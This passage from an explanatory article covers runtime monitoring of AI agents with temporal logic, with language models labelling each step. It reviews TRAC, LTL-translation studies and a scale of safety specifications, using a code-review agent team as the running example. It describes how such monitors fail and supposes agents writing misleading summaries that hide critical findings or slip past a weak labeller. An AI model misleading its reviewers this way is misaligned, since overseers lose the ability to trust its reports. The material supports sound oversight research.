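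The errors may well not be independent, because a language model that misjudges a phrase once will probably misjudge it again. With an error rate of 1% and 100 messages per run, false alarms could affect as few as 1% of runs, if the errors always occur together, or every run, if each contains exactly one error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a related problem. If a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

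The formula also affects how much a wrong label matters. Under requirement A, a false *approve* early in the run permanently stops the monitor from reporting violations, but a wrong label after a genuine approval has no effect.

### Language models as labellers for LTL

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tests a division of labour in which a language model labels each step of a run and a program checks the order. Its system, TRAC, uses *progression*, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) requires the agent to pick something up and later put it down. Once the agent has picked something up, only F putdown remains. The run has violated the original formula if the rewriting produces *false*, and satisfied it if the result is *true*.

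An operator can read the remaining formula, see which rule failed, and add rules during a run without rebuilding an automaton. In rare cases, progression leaves a verdict undecided even though the events so far already determine it.

The logs came from language model agents in three simulated environments. In Trucks, an agent delivered 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, it cooked a meal under four rules, one of which allowed it to take the knife only if it cut something within four steps. In ScienceWorld, it carried out a task with a thermometer under five rules. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. Alamdari and colleagues compared four ways of finding the violations:

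- *Judge*: a language model reads the log and the rules in English.
- *Judge with examples*: it also sees examples of compliance and violation.
- *Judge with examples and labels*: it also receives the true propositions at every step.
- *TRAC*: a language model only labels the steps, and the monitor finds the violations.

TRAC had the highest F1 scores. With small models as labellers, it matched or exceeded the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs much more to run.

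The judges that received true labels show where this advantage comes from. The labels did not reliably improve their scores, so much of their error must have come from reasoning about the order of events. That is the part that the logic takes over. TRAC's remaining errors come from its labels, whose accuracy varied more between environments than between models:

| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
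|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In Trucks, more than one label in five was wrong and a larger model did not help, although the paper calls language models highly effective labellers. If the errors were independent, ten labels in a row would all be right only about 8% of the time. TRAC still did best in Trucks, so many of the errors probably occurred together or had no effect on a verdict.

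The scoring also favoured TRAC. The correct answers were the verdicts TRAC gave when hand-written code supplied the labels, so TRAC with perfect labels would score 100% by definition. If a formula did not match its English rule, a judge that read the rule correctly would lose points. The proof that TRAC's final verdicts are always right likewise assumes a perfect labeller.

In these experiments, TRAC restarted each rule after a final verdict so that one wrong label would not determine the verdict for the rest of the run. Restarting can change what a rule means. For example, a manager could write requirement A as ¬merge W approve. An approval satisfies this formula, and the published procedure then restores the original formula, so the legitimate merge that follows counts as a violation. Restarting only after violations would avoid this problem.

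### How well models follow order on their own

To isolate temporal reasoning, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces whose steps are trivial to label, each listing an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. The models had to decide whether a whole trace satisfied a rule, and guessing would be right half the time. A simple rule required one event followed later by another, while a complex rule branched into 16 possible sequences.

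On the simple rule, the smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The larger models remained accurate on the simple rule, but their accuracy fell similarly on the complex one. Accuracy also fell when a model had to judge up to 20 rules at once, or when each step described more objects. Wording the rule more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help.

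The strongest models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may decline later or less. The models also had no tools. A model that can run code could write a monitor and apply it to the trace, so that a program would again check the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues leave this option to future work.

### Looking a few steps ahead

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several continuations from the agent's model and counts how many break a rule within three steps. If the share is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

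- *Resample*: draw five outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Remind*: add the rule at risk to the prompt.
- *Switch*: use the output of a second copy of the model, whose prompt asks it only to obey the rules.

ProbGuard takes its probabilities from past runs, whereas TRAC samples continuations from the current model, given its full history. TRAC's approach avoids the Markov assumption but needs extra model calls at every step. The sampled continuations also contain no new input, so they can't reveal a risk that depends on a tool's reply.

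For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and no reduction came with a significant loss of task performance. The size of the reduction varied, so an operator would have to test which intervention suits a particular agent.

Resampling could backfire for J, where the labeller is the weak point. Suppose all of an agent's draft summaries are misleading and the labeller misses one in ten. A single draft has a 10% chance of passing, but with five independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the monitor then selects one that passes. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

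### Translating English into formulas

Few managers can write LTL, so researchers have tried to have language models do it. In 2024, Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, divided the work into four stages:

1. The model replaces each place or condition in the sentence with a variable and translates the result into past-time LTL.
2. It breaks the formula into its parts and writes an equation for each.
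3. It writes a Python monitor that stores the current and previous value of each part.
4. It tests the monitor on one trace that should satisfy the rule and one that should violate it.

GPT-4 translated 28 of 30 sentences correctly, and GPT-3.5 translated 13 with the same prompt. In one of its errors, GPT-3.5 applied a "whenever" clause only to a single event, a mistake similar to the manager's omission of the G. In the second stage, adding two simple checks, one of which compared the number of variables before and after, raised GPT-3.5's successes from 11 to 23 of 30 and GPT-4's from 25 to 30.

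The paper reports that 94.34% of the monitors produced by the whole process were correct. That figure is impossible for the 15 specifications tested, since 14 of 15 would be 93.3%. The model's own test of the finished monitor was right in 11 of 15 cases and rejected a correct monitor in the other four.

Dantas and colleagues report much worse results in their survey, with only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations having the right meaning on one benchmark. The lower number comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of its outputs and problems with a solution in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The survey gives 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model.

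The drop from 94.4% to 24.8% shows that running a planner is a poor test of meaning, because a planner can also solve the wrong problem. Zuo and colleagues instead turn the output and the correct answer into graphs of objects and facts, add any facts that the goal implies, and check whether the graphs match.

These percentages are weak evidence about rules like requirement A. They come from older models and toy domains such as stacking blocks, and one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong. More than half of the block-stacking problems contain 41 to 60 facts. A model that got each fact right 97% of the time, independently, would get only 22% of 50-fact problems right, whereas requirement A has only two propositions. However, Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains, and Cohen and Peled's better result comes from short sentences, mostly about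 robots.

Newer work on LTL also tests meaning separately from syntax. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if it allows exactly the same traces as a reference formula, which the program Spot can check. For requirement A, a model might write ¬merge U approve instead of ¬merge W approve. Only the second allows a run in which the reviewer refuses and nobody merges. A manager who can't read either formula can still say whether such a run should be allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find examples like this, which one candidate specification allows and another forbids.

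*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares six language models on only 15 requirements, which range from easy to very hard. One more correct translation therefore raises a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

The check is harder for strategic rules such as requirement G. A correct translation may use different names for the agents and propositions, and there is no shared model on which to compare the formulas. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a language model to judge whether a translation that doesn't match the reference exactly has the same meaning, so the evaluation depends on another labeller.

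### Formal rules with unreliable labels

Dantas and colleagues argue that a wrong specification gives false assurance, because a model checker may find no violation in an unsafe plan. Wrong labels can also give false assurance during a run. Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

Giving up the formula would not solve this. A language model that judges the whole trace still has to interpret each message, so it can make the same labelling mistakes and also get the order wrong, and its single answer does not show which kind of mistake occurred. With separate labels, an auditor can find the label behind a verdict, correct it and run the check again. The team can also use ordinary code for propositions such as *merge* and use the language model only for those that need it.

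This defence is convincing for rules that have simple labels but a complicated order, like those in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments. J's temporal part, by contrast, is trivial, so the monitor is only as good as the labeller, and the formula mainly makes the result look more rigorous than it is. A verdict of "no violation" should come with the labeller's measured error rates. Even a monitor that applies its rules correctly can miss most unsafe runs, as happened on R-Judge.

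The manager can replace part of J with narrower rules, for example that the summary must name every open finding and that its test counts must match the log. AgentLTL similarly checks that an answer cites items the agent retrieved. Such rules are easier to label, but a summary can satisfy them and still mislead, for instance by putting the one critical finding last in a list of forty.

### From limited rules to everything people want

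Dalrymple and colleagues place safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The examples here apply it to the code-review team.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agents work without rules |
| 1 | People judge by intuition | The reviewer reads the summary and decides |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A language model judges the log against "do not mislead the reviewer" |
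| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Requirement A |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with learned components for some concepts | Requirement J with a language model as labeller |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | A model drafts the narrower rules for summaries and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal account of safe software development |
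| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | No example exists |

The scale ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if someone implemented them successfully, not by how likely an implementation is to succeed. For example, J is a level above A, even though a monitor for A is far more dependable.

Levels 6 and 7 are much harder to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. The ten requirements for the code-review team also leave out much of what its manager wants. A team could meet all of them and still merge a patch that makes the program useless to its customers, because none of them specifies what the program is for.

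For the near term, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They also note that a property of the whole system can be easier to formalise than the correctness of one part. For example, engineers may be unable to define correct object recognition for a self-driving car but can still define what the car must avoid. The manager can do something similar for J. Requirement D blocks a merge if the latest test results known to the Committer include a failure, even if a misleading summary has persuaded the reviewer to approve it. If the summary hides a flaw that no test covers, the team still depends on a reviewer who looks beyond the summary.
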